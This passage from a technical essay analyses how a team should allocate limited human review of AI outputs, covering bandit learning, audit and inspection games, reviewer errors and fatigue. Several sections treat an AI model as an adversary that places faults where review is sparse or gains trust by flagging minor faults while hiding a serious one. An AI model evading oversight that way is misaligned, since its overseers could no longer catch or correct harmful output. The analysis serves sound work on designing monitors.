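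The timing of the random reviews matters as well as their number. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner that acts in every round but can see only B of the T results. They prove that the regret is at least of order (KV)^(1/3) T/B^(1/3). At a 5% review rate, this is 2.7 times the bound for a learner that sees everything. They also warn against long gaps without feedback, during which a change can go unnoticed. A team should therefore spread its random reviews over the day instead of doing them all on Monday morning. (Their algorithm for reaching the bound extends MASTER's scheduling, so the error may affect it too, but the lower bound doesn't depend on that algorithm.)

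When the team knows the date of an update, it could reset all its estimates immediately. It would lose about 55 catches during a day of relearning, whether or not anything had changed. If it waits for the detector instead, it loses none if the rates are the same and about 85 if B and C have swapped. An immediate reset is therefore better only if a swap of that size is more than about 65% likely. For types that the team reviews heavily, it can usually keep its estimates until the detector finds a change.

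Type A needs a different response because the team sees so little of it. For the first few days after an update, the team could move the 52 targeted reviews of type B to type A, raising type A reviews from 40 to 92 a day. The team would then watch type B less closely and, if nothing had changed, catch 1.8 fewer faults a day. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* suggests a higher audit rate for newly launched models, and separate tests for each model so that an update to one doesn't erase the information about the others. If faults in type A are especially severe, as in the payment example, even a small rise would matter and would take thousands of reviews to confirm, so the extra reviews should continue for weeks.

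After retraining the model on reviewed outputs, the team should keep its random floor even if reviewers catch far fewer faults. In the example where type C improves to a 2% fault rate, a month of reviews with a floor of 50 a day is enough to show that the overall fault rate has fallen from 1.84% to 1.12%.

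## What if faults are placed to avoid review?

The best policy in the shared example never reviews type A, so anyone who learns this can hide a fault there, knowing that no one will review it. This adversary could be a user who gets an AI agent to write malicious code, a contractor paid for every accepted output, or an AI model, since some models have acted to avoid oversight in tests. If the adversary can freely put faults anywhere, the team's best defence is the fixed 5% review rate, which still lets 95% of the faults through. Targeted review becomes worthwhile again when faults are hard to disguise or the penalty for getting caught is high.

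### An adversary who plans in advance

An *oblivious* adversary chooses the whole sequence of outputs before the first review. It may know the team's algorithm, but it can't respond to the reviews. Immorlica and colleagues show that even this adversary makes low regret impossible when the team can move its budget across time. They therefore use the *competitive ratio*, the benchmark's value divided by the learner's. Their benchmark is the best fixed distribution, a plan that reviews with constant probabilities until the budget runs out.

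In their simplest case, as in the half-time example, the learner must decide how many reviews to save. Suppose a team has 10,000 outputs and 5,000 reviews. The fault rate, scaled down from theirs, is 10% in the first half and then either doubles or falls to zero. If it falls to zero, the best constant plan reviews the whole first half and catches 500 faults. If it doubles, the best constant plan reviews every second output throughout and catches 750. A learner that uses 4,000 reviews in the first half and 1,000 in the second catches 400 or 600, which is four fifths of the benchmark in both cases. Any other split does worse in one of the two cases, so no learner can guarantee a ratio of benchmark to faults caught below 5/4.

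The ratio gets worse with more stages. Suppose the invented team's day has 20 blocks of 500 outputs. The fault rate is 1% in the first block, 2% in the second and so on, until the faults stop for good at a point the learner doesn't know. The plan with the best guarantee uses about 217 reviews on the first block, 54 on the second, 36 on the third and only 5 on the last.

| Faults stop after block | Best constant plan | Best guaranteed plan | Fixed 5% rate |
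|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.5 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 52.5 | 22.8 | 52.5 |

The guaranteed plan always has a ratio of 2.3, while the fixed rate's ratio ranges from 1 to 20. In this construction, the unavoidable ratio grows like half the logarithm of T/B, so it stays at 2.3 when the review rate stays at 5% and grows like log T when the budget is a shrinking share of the outputs. Immorlica and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves a ratio of order log T. It picks a random estimate of the benchmark's total reward from a list in which each value is a constant multiple of the one before, and uses that estimate to set the time horizon in the Lagrangian game.

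The best dynamic policy is a much harder benchmark. Suppose a team has only 20 reviews for 10,000 outputs, and all the faults are in one block of 20 consecutive outputs. Someone who knows the block catches 20 faults. The learner can test at most 20 of the 500 blocks, so it usually finds nothing. The general lower bound on the ratio is T/B², which is 25 here, but it applies only when B is below √T. If the team had 500 reviews and the faults filled one of 20 blocks of 500 outputs, it could test one output in each block and have plenty of reviews left when it found the right one.

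### A regret bound that assumes no free skip

*Unifying the stochastic and the adversarial Bandits with Knapsack* (Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh, 2018) proves a result that seems to contradict these lower bounds. Its algorithm has regret of order √(BK log K) for K actions and a single budget B, even when an oblivious adversary chooses all rewards and costs.

The difference is that every action in their model uses at least c_min > 0 of the budget, and the process ends only when the budget runs out. Waiting can't save any budget, so the learner doesn't need to estimate whether better opportunities will come later. In the review problem, a skip uses no reviews, and time is a second resource because the day ends after 10,000 outputs whether or not any reviews are left.

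The regret bound also contains the factor 1/c_min^(3/2), which becomes infinite when an action uses none of the review budget. With 500 reviews and two actions, the bound is about 69 catches if both actions use a full review. If skipping used a twentieth of a review, the bound would be about 6,200, far more than the day's 184 faults. The result suits a reviewer who always reviews an output and only has to decide which of several never-empty queues to take it from.

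### The 1/ρ guarantee and the fixed rate

*Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer, 2022) gives a single algorithm for stable and adversarial conditions, which can be run without knowing which conditions apply. It is a version of the Lagrangian game that caps the Lagrange multiplier on reviews at 1/ρ, where ρ = B/T is the review rate. Under stable conditions, regret grows like √T. Against an oblivious adversary, the competitive ratio is at most 1/ρ, apart from regret terms, as long as the budget grows in proportion to T.

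A ratio of 1/ρ improves on log T in theory because it doesn't grow with T. But for the invented team 1/ρ is 20, and a team can achieve that ratio without learning anything, by reviewing B of the T outputs at random. Each fault then has probability ρ of review, wherever the adversary put it. If F is the total value of all faults, random review catches ρF on average, and no policy can catch more than F. The ratio is therefore at most 1/ρ, with no regret terms to subtract.

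The proof by Bernasconi and colleagues compares the algorithm with a mixture that, with probability ρ, uses the best strategy for an unlimited budget and otherwise does nothing. When the only choice is between "review" and "skip", that strategy is to review everything, so the mixture is the same as the fixed sampling rate. If the budget doesn't refill, the algorithm's guarantee is 9.2 catches a day minus several error terms. One of these is 2/ρ, or 40 catches, which makes the guarantee for a single day negative and therefore useless.

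For a review-or-skip decision, the adversarial guarantee gives no reason to prefer learning to fixed sampling, but it does limit the risk of trying a learning algorithm. If the fault rates are stable, it eventually approaches 84 catches a day, and if they aren't, it does about as well as the fixed rate over a long period. The guarantee is more valuable when there are several ways to review an output, because the fixed-rate plan doesn't show which of them works best.

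### Plans that stay close to the roster

These ratios are high mainly because the benchmark can spend its budget at the right time. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing the learner only with strategies that spend at a steady pace. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines D as the largest gap, at any point, between a plan's total spending so far and that of a given schedule. If the schedule spreads 500 reviews evenly over the day, a plan that reviews the first 500 outputs gets 475 reviews ahead. The best policy in the shared example usually stays within about 50 reviews of the schedule.

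Against F plans that stay within D of the schedule, their algorithm has regret of order (√T + D)√(log F), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For eight plans within 50 reviews of the roster over thirty days, the regret is about 860 catches, ignoring constants. If the fault rates match those in the shared example, the best policy makes 2,244 more catches than the fixed rate in that time. But the algorithm requires data on what every option would have yielded, which a review team can't observe.

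### An adversary who reacts

An *adaptive* adversary changes its behaviour in response to what the learner does. Suppose incident reports show each evening which type contained the day's 184 faults, and the team concentrates on that type the next day. The adversary expects this and alternates the faults between types A and C. The reviewers check A when the faults are in C, and C when the faults are in A, so they catch nothing.

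Ordinary regret is a misleading measure of this loss. On the recorded outputs, reviewing all of type C every day would have caught 184 faults every second day, or 92 a day on average. But if the team had done that, the adversary would have left the faults in type A, and the team would still have caught none. The fixed rate would have caught 9.2 a day even with the adversary responding.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose *policy regret* to correct this. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. Ordinary regret compares the learner's loss with

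Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y),

as if the learner had secretly switched to action y while the adversary went on reacting to its old actions. Policy regret uses

Σ fₜ(y, …, y),

which is the loss if the learner had used y from the start and the adversary had reacted to that. The distinction matters because a learner can achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the adversary into making every option equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

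Low policy regret is impossible against an adversary with unlimited memory. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the adversary picks an action that the learner chooses first with some probability p. If the learner starts with this action, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing. Over T rounds, the learner loses about pT on average, while always choosing any other action would have lost nothing. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because all actions have the same loss within each round.

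If the adversary remembers only the last m rounds, the learner can keep each choice for a batch of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and judge the choice by its average result. An algorithm with ordinary regret R(J) over J rounds then has policy regret of at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For a standard bandit algorithm, the best batch length makes this bound grow like T^(2/3). If the team chooses one of its eight fixed rules each day and the adversary remembers only the previous day, the bound takes more than two years to fall below the largest possible loss. It still supports the practical rule of testing a routing policy for longer than an adversary needs to respond. On the first day, the best policy might catch 84 faults only because nobody has moved them yet.

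### Why the uniform rate is the best defence

The team can instead look for a policy that works even if the adversary knows it. Suppose all faults are equally severe, and the adversary can put a fault in any type without any effort. The team reviews a share pᵢ of the Nᵢ outputs of type i, with Σ Nᵢpᵢ ≤ B. The adversary sees these shares and puts the fault in the type with the lowest share.

The average of the pᵢ, weighted by the number of outputs, can't be higher than B/T, so the lowest pᵢ can't be either. The team can reach that limit only by reviewing every type at the rate B/T. The adversary can put its fault in an output drawn at random from the whole day, which limits the chance of finding it to B/T, whatever the team's policy. Neither side can improve on these strategies, so the value of the game is a 5% chance of catching the fault.

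| Review plan | Catches with the usual faults | Catches with all 184 faults in type A |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 84 | 0 |
| Best policy with 100 random reviews | 81.2 | 1.84 |
| 250 random reviews, the rest on type C | 54.6 | 4.6 |
| Fixed 5% rate | 9.2 | 9.2 |

A floor of 100 random reviews is a weak defence because it covers only 1% of type A. The fixed rate covers 5%, but still misses 19 of every 20 faults. Random review is more effective if the adversary has to succeed repeatedly. The chance that 14 faults all escape review is about 49% at a 5% rate, while at 1% it takes 69 faults to bring that chance down to half.

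These figures also assume that every fault is deliberate. If an adversary moves only some of the faults to type A and the rest follow their usual pattern, the best policy catches more faults than the fixed rate does until the adversary has moved about 89% of them. If the adversary has moved a tenth, each deliberate fault would have to do about 73 times as much harm as each of the others to make the fixed rate better.

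The uniform rate is no longer the best defence when severities differ. In the payment example, type A faults do fifty times as much harm, so the adversary will choose type A even if the team gives it all 500 reviews. The team should therefore do that, which raises type A's review rate to 6.25%. Reviewers' skills can also limit the defence. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) models auditors who lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. If the example team's reviewers could do only 100 type A reviews a day, no allocation could raise that type's rate above 1.25%.

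### Keeping some inspections in reserve

*Inspection games* extend this reasoning over time. They have applications in arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion. In the version by von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector has m inspections for n periods. The inspectee can count the inspections and may commit a violation in any period, and the game ends if the inspector catches one. A violation that succeeds brings a reward, and one that the inspector catches costs b times that reward. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects the next period with probability

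p = s(n−1, m−1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) bᵐ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to m,

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n.

If getting caught carries no penalty, b is zero and the formula reduces to p = m/n. This is a fixed sampling rate, except that it adjusts to the number of reviews left. If the invented team has 230 reviews left for the last 5,000 outputs, it should review the next one with probability 4.6%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of undetected violations or their rewards, so the inspector doesn't need to know what happened in the periods it skipped.

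A penalty makes it worthwhile to hold inspections back. With one inspection for 20 periods, the formula gives an inspection rate of 1/(20 + b) in the first period. Raising the penalty b from 0 to 20 lowers that rate from 5% to 2.5%, and the inspector still has the inspection at the start of the last period more than half the time. But the expected gain from a single intended violation falls by half, from 0.95 to 0.475 of the reward.

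The inspector does even better by publicly committing to the same random schedule. The inspectee then acts legally while any inspections remain. A review team can therefore publish its sampling rate, but it should not let anyone discover that the day's reviews have run out.

### When disguise is expensive

The uniform rate is the best defence only because the adversary can choose any type without penalty. In practice, a malicious change to a payment system may be hard to pass off as a spelling correction. Suppose an undetected fault is worth 1 to the adversary and naturally belongs to type C. Disguising it as type B subtracts 0.1 from the adversary's expected gain, and disguising it as type A subtracts 0.2.

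The team should choose review rates that leave the adversary no better off in one type than in another:

1 − p_C = 1 − 0.1 − p_B = 1 − 0.2 − p_A.

With 500 reviews, the solution is to review 22.6% of type C, 12.6% of type B and 2.6% of type A. The adversary's expected gain falls from 0.95 under the uniform rate to 0.774. The same reviews would catch about 27 of the usual 184 faults, three times as many as under the uniform rate. Some targeting is therefore worthwhile even if disguising a fault reduces the adversary's gain only modestly. But the best policy from the shared example would be the best defence only if disguising a fault as type B removed at least 94% of the gain and disguising it as type A removed all of it.

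*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) finds the same structure in a more general model. In one example, a hospital audits how employees use patient records. The hospital announces its audit probabilities, and an employee then chooses the most attractive violation. At the optimum, each other target either needs no audits, because it isn't tempting enough, or gets just enough audits to be as attractive as the one the employee chooses. This holds when the hospital uses some punishment and doesn't audit any target with certainty. Blocki and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the probabilities because a defence should not depend on secrecy.

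### When getting caught is expensive

Penalties reduce the number of random reviews a team needs. If the adversary gains 1 from an undetected fault and loses x when caught, a review rate of p deters it when p is above 1/(1 + x). At a 5% rate, x has to exceed 19. With 100 random reviews, which cover 1% of outputs, x has to exceed 99. If the penalty is that large, the team can deter deliberate faults with those 100 reviews and use its other 400 to catch 81.2 ordinary faults a day in total.

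In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study many people who may each misreport their type to obtain a benefit, such as applicants for income support who understate their savings. The model assumes the worst outcome for the auditor among those in which nobody gains by changing their own report. The researchers prove that a higher penalty never hurts the auditor, who can reduce the audit rate in proportion and leave everyone's incentives unchanged.

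A small change in the audit rate near the threshold can greatly change the auditor's payoff. In one of the paper's examples, the two types receive payments of 1 and 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher type is 4. Below an audit rate of one quarter, everyone claims the higher type, and above it everyone tells the truth. At exactly one quarter, people are indifferent and the auditor's worst-case payoff is 0.25, but at a slightly higher rate the payoff is almost 1.875. A team that relies on deterrence should therefore keep its rate a little above the calculated minimum.

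When the audit budget is limited, there is a minimum below which deterrence can fail completely. If B/n, the number of audits per person, is no more than the extra payment for claiming the top type instead of the next one, divided by the penalty, then universal claims to the top type are an equilibrium under any audit policy. At 5%, the penalty must exceed 20 times that extra payment. (The figure is 20 rather than 19 because the penalty here includes the loss of the benefit.)

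Das and colleagues also show that an auditor gains nothing by adjusting the rates after seeing the reports, provided that each person is too small to affect the overall pattern and that penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms. Learning can still help an auditor who doesn't know how common each type is. Their algorithm tries a short list of audit plans and has regret of order √T, even if the mix of types changes every round. This bound doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Arora and colleagues, because people in this model react only to the current plan and the benchmark takes their reactions into account.

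Penalties can also do harm. Blocki and colleagues count severe punishment as a loss, since fear of heavy fines can make a workplace less productive. A team that penalises every fault may also punish honest mistakes. If the adversary is an AI model, the team could withdraw or retrain it, but that deters the model only if its behaviour depends on what it predicts will happen.

### An AI that knows its action is harmful

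Oversight can fail even without an adversary. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models an AI and a human who want the same outcome but have different information. The AI knows the quality of its proposed action, and the human knows how much each result matters. The AI can act or ask for oversight. If it asks, the human can trust the proposal or step in.

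In Tong's example, a warehouse robot plans to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see. The action has an expected value of −840 if the bracket is broken and +430 if it is sound. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the proposal is dangerous, so the expected value looks positive:

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

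The operator would step in only if the chance of danger were above 430/1,270, or about 34%. If the operator treats the robot's request for oversight as uninformative, asking costs 100 and changes nothing, so the robot doesn't ask and the shelf comes down.

The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger. The operator then learns everything that matters from the request and stops the robot. The robot puts the chance that this operator would want to stop a dangerous action at 50%, and asking is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. This arrangement gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal over always acting. Tong calls the range of cases in which a credible request would help but an uninformative one would not a "slab" of avoidable harm. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent that finds a hidden bug in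 a change its manager can't assess.

Repetition can also solve the problem, though it involves some loss. In the warehouse example, the first fallen shelf or dropped item reveals the danger, because a sound bracket never causes either. This takes about 1.1 attempts on average. If the operator responds to earlier requests but not to the current one, the robot can also keep asking until the operator learns what its requests mean. The first request then brings a loss and no immediate benefit, so asking is worthwhile only if the operator is somewhat more likely to want the action stopped.

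An AI's own warnings could be the most useful part of the context for a review team, provided they are rare enough to carry information. Tong's solution also depends on shared goals. An AI with other aims could build trust by flagging ordinary faults while leaving one important fault a day unflagged. If the team reviewed only flagged outputs and a random 1% of the rest, it would find such a fault about once every 100 days.

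## What if reviewers make mistakes?

A reviewer can pass a faulty output (a *miss*) or reject a sound one (a *false alarm*). Misses reduce the number of catches, but if reviewers miss a constant share of each type's faults, learned routing still finds the best use of those reviewers. False alarms can permanently send reviews to the wrong outputs, because the team records them as catches.

### Misses hide faults

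Suppose reviewers find 90% of the faults in type B but only 15% of those in type C, perhaps because type C outputs are long and their faults are subtle. A review of type C then catches 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 faults on average, and a review of type B catches 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036. The policy that was best for perfect reviewers, with 400 reviews of C and 100 of B, now catches 15.6 faults a day. Using all 500 reviews on type B catches 18. A learner will switch to reviewing only type B, and it should, because the recorded catches are real and these reviewers can't catch more.

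The regret guarantee therefore still holds. But in the same records, type C has a fault rate of 3%, when its true rate is 20%. A manager who trusted the recorded rates would think type C slightly safer than type B, although 80 type C faults get through every day. A random floor doesn't correct this, because reviewers miss the same kinds of faults in random reviews. If they find 90% of the faults in type A, the overall fault rate estimated from random reviews will be 1.06% instead of 1.84%.

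The misleading rate can also lead the team to overlook the best way to improve. If training raised the share of type C faults that reviewers catch from 15% to 30%, those outputs would again be worth reviewing, and the team could catch 27.6 faults a day.

### False alarms redirect reviews

Now suppose the training has worked, but reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the sound outputs in type B and none of those in type C.

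| Type | Real catches per review | False alarms per review | Recorded catches per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.084 |
| C | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |

A learner that counts every rejection as a catch moves all 500 reviews to type B. Recorded catches rise from 32.4 to 42 a day, while real catches fall from 27.6 to 18. More data doesn't help, because the guarantee of low regret now applies to rejections rather than to faults caught.

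The damage comes from error rates that differ between types. As before, p is a type's fault rate and q the reviewers' detection rate. If f is the chance that a reviewer rejects a sound output, a review ends in a rejection with probability

pq + (1 − p)f = f + p(q − f).

If q and f are the same for every type and q is larger than f, this probability rises with p, so the learner still ranks the types correctly but needs more data. With q at 90% and f at 5% everywhere, ranking A and B takes about 800 reviews of each type, compared with 200 for perfect reviewers. In the example above, by contrast, any false-alarm rate above 2.5% in type B draws reviews away from type C.

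False alarms also waste sound work. If a false alarm does h times as much harm as a fault, a review of type B is worth 0.036 − 0.048h. Reviewing type B does more harm than good when h exceeds 0.75.

### Bad days and lasting bias

Bandit theorists treat wrong verdicts as *corrupted feedback*. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a model in which each round produces a true reward for every arm, and an adversary may change these rewards before the learner sees the one for the arm it chose. The total corruption, Γ, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward in that round. A reviewer's honest mistakes add to Γ in the same way as deliberate ones.

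Standard algorithms are fragile because they base most of their decisions on a few early observations. Suppose a team of otherwise perfect reviewers ranks the types after 50 reviews of each and never updates the ranking. If one careless reviewer misses the ten or so faults in the type C sample, the team drops type C and catches 64 fewer faults a day from then on. If the team instead reviewed at least 50 randomly chosen outputs a day and kept adding the results to its record, type C would rank above type B again after about a week.

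The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues runs several learners in parallel. The fast ones decide early but tolerate little corruption. The slow ones use only a small random share of the rounds, so they receive a small share of the corruption. When a slow learner rules out an arm, the faster ones must drop it too. Regret grows linearly with Γ, which Lykouris and colleagues prove is unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret is logarithmic when the feedback is clean. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improves the algorithm's regret bound, also without needing to know Γ in advance.

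Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to contextual BwK in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*. Their best bound is of order √T + Γ, up to logarithmic factors. It requires a budget proportional to T, sufficiently varied data on each action, and a known upper limit on the corruption, which replaces Γ in the bound. They also allow for false records of resource use, which distort the learner's estimates, the shadow price and the point at which the budget seems to run out. If reviewers under-reported the time they spent on long outputs, this would be a problem for a team that budgets in minutes but not for one that counts whole reviews.

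These bounds are more useful when reviewers have one bad day than when they have a lasting bias. In the false-alarm example, the reviewers would wrongly reject about 77 type B outputs a day if they saw all of them. One such day adds 77 to Γ, and its effect on average performance fades over time. If every day is like this, Γ grows in proportion to T and is about 2,300 after thirty days, four times √T. The bound then allows a loss every day indefinitely, and in the example the loss is 9.6 catches a day.

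### Rare faults are easier to miss

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets in visual searches when targets are rare. They call this the *prevalence effect*. Similarly, Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable AI agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people grow complacent, though they don't measure this.

One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something they rarely see. Signal detection theory makes this precise. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer a noisy impression of how suspicious it is, and that the reviewer rejects the output if the impression exceeds a threshold. Reviewer skill is the distance between the average impressions of faulty and sound outputs, in standard deviations. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how to calculate it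 from test results:

d′ = z(share of faults found) − z(share of sound outputs rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who finds 90% of faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs has a d′ of 2.93.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′ above the average impression of a sound output. This threshold rises as faults become rarer. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.93 who always uses it.

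| Queue | Share with a fault | Faults found | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A only | 0.5% | 36% | 0.05% |
| Fixed sampling rate | 1.84% | 54% | 0.2% |
| Best policy | 16.8% | 82% | 2.2% |

Learned routing may therefore help reviewers spot faults, as well as choosing better outputs for them to review. With the detection rates in the table, reviewers catch 5 faults a day under the fixed rate and 69 under the best policy, so the ratio rises from 9 to 14. These figures are only illustrative because the experiments mostly used images, and the effect may be larger or smaller for code and text.

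If reviewers get the outputs from the random floor in a separate pile, they will soon notice that it contains almost no faults and may check it less carefully. The team should mix random and targeted outputs in one queue without marking which is which.

### Disagreement and fatigue

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a fault. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, needing approval or forbidden, deliberately including many difficult cases. Three simulated reviewers, played by language models, labelled the same actions. One was told to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. The majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time.

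No people took part, so 0.52 does not measure human agreement. But if real reviewers differ as much, how a team assigns work can bias its records. For example, a type that always goes to the cautious reviewer will look more faulty than it is. Assigning reviewers to types at random prevents this.

Turan also modelled how fatigue affects the number of actions a system should send to a human. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

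| Reviews before fatigue starts | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, sending every action to the reviewer is less safe than sending about two thirds. That result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from people. It also depends on the order of review, because an extra review does harm only if it tires the reviewer before a dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, the extra reviews would come last and could only help. A team that reviews finished outputs can sort them by risk, but an agent waiting for approval can't always be moved to the back of the queue.

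*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of fatigue in mammogram reading, in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. If five reviewers split the invented team's 500 reviews evenly and each reviewer's detection rate fell steadily from 78% to 66%, they would catch about 60 of the 84 faults.

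With that decline, the 100 reviews of type B would still be worthwhile. In a randomly ordered queue, they would leave reviewers more tired for some of the type C outputs, but they would reduce total catches only if each review lowered the detection rate by more than about 0.3 percentage points. The mammography figure is 0.12 points per review, while Turan's assumed curve falls by 2 points per review once fatigue starts. The point at which another review starts to reduce total catches depends on how quickly the detection rate falls, which nobody seems to have measured for people who check AI agents.

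Fatigue also breaks the regret guarantees' assumption that reviewing one output doesn't change the value of reviewing the next. Zhang and colleagues address this with a method called FALCON, which decides whether an AI or a person should classify each image in a sequence. FALCON counts the images the person has already classified and uses reinforcement learning to decide when to rely on that person. Two penalties, which work like the shadow price, keep the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit.

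Tests of FALCON used four image datasets and simulated people, whose accuracy rose during a short warm-up and then fell along an S-shaped curve. Each score is the accuracy averaged over all ways of dividing the work between person and AI. On one set of photographs, when people tired quickly and every method had trained on that pattern, FALCON scored 72.4 and the best alternative scored 67.4. When people hardly tired, the scores were 79.6 and 78.8. Tracking fatigue therefore helps mainly when fatigue is severe. In the simulation, every image was equally tiring and people recovered only between sessions.

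### Does review build skill or erode it?

Reviewers' skills may decline over months of reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing that work themselves and gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers will reward outputs that are easy to approve, which makes careful review even harder.

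Learned routing could strengthen this loop. If training makes faults in type C outputs harder to notice, reviewers find fewer of them, the recorded fault rate falls, and the learner sends fewer type C outputs to review.

The most discussed field evidence for skill loss comes from colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors' detection rate for adenomas, a kind of growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients seen before and after the introduction of AI differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

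A theoretical model by Gan and Gan shows why an organisation might knowingly let reviewers' skills decline. Human skill adds less when an automatic checker is good, so an organisation that minimises its total costs pays for less practice. In one simulation, a better checker raised detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it worked. When it failed, people caught only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% in the organisation with the weaker checker. Reviewers need spare skill when a failure starts because retraining takes time. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to help, they need 37% more skill than the minimum.

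*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models the opposite effect, in which review builds skill. A piece of work passes through three stages, each with its own AI and specialist, and succeeds only if all three results are correct. There is time for only one review per period. Each specialist initially corrects 40% of the AI errors they review. Each review has a 25% chance of raising that specialist's rate to the next level, first to 65% and then to 90%. Corrections can also improve the AI.

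Over 30 periods, the best adaptive policy produced 10.9% more net output than assigning reviews to stages at random. A simple rule that sends the next review to the stage with the least accurate AI, and breaks ties in favour of the more skilled specialist, did almost exactly as well. When Heydari removed human learning, the best adaptive policy's advantage over the best schedule fixed in advance fell by more than half.

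In Heydari's model every review counts as practice and nobody forgets, whereas Mitchell and colleagues describe people who approve one routine request after another. Learned routing may make review more like practice, because reviewers see faults more often, but it also concentrates that practice on some types of fault. With a random floor of 50 reviews a day, the whole team sees about one type A fault every five days, so it could get worse at recognising them.

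### Measuring reviewers' errors

The most direct remedy is to plant known faults in the queue and count how many the reviewers find. Planting ten a day would use 2% of the invented team's reviews and reduce catches by about 0.4. Large differences in detection rates show up quickly. If reviewers find 90% of type B faults and 15% of type C faults, then of the first ten planted in each type, they will find about nine in B and one or two in C.

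The test also needs outputs known to be sound, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 sound cases reduces this to 0.16.

Once the team knows q and f, it can correct a recorded rejection rate r:

p = (r − f)/(q − f).

In the false-alarm example, this gives (0.084 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 4% for type B and 0.06/0.30 = 20% for type C, which are the true rates. Ranking the types by p × q then sends the reviews back to type C. The team has to leave planted faults out of the routing records, or the learner will direct reviews toward them. The correction also fails if planted faults are easier to find than natural ones.

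False alarms take less work to find than misses because, once the learner has moved to type B, all the false alarms are among the 42 outputs that reviewers reject each day, while the misses are among the 458 that they pass. The team could require someone to reproduce each fault before it counts as a catch, as the security firms in Anthropic's programme do. Type B's recorded rate would then fall from 8.4% to 3.6%, and the learner would return to type C.

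Finding the faults that reviewers miss requires a second review of outputs that have already passed. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, a second review of every type C output catches another p × q × (1 − q) faults per output. This is more than the 0.036 caught by a first review of type B when the detection rate in type C is between about 24% and 76%. Below that range, the second reviewer also misses most faults, and above it, few faults remain after the first review.

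Double review also helps estimate the total number of faults, including those both reviewers missed. Suppose two people who each detect 15% of faults check all 400 type C outputs. On average, each finds 12 faults, 1.8 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is 12 × 12/1.8 = 80, which matches the true number. If some faults are hard for everyone to detect, the reviewers will find more of the same faults and the estimate will be too low.

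Trial evidence supports choosing which cases get a second review. Heydari describes the MASAI mammography trial, in which an AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists read each scan. Compared with two readings of every scan, this reduced reading workload by 44.3% with a similar cancer detection rate. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which scans to read twice.

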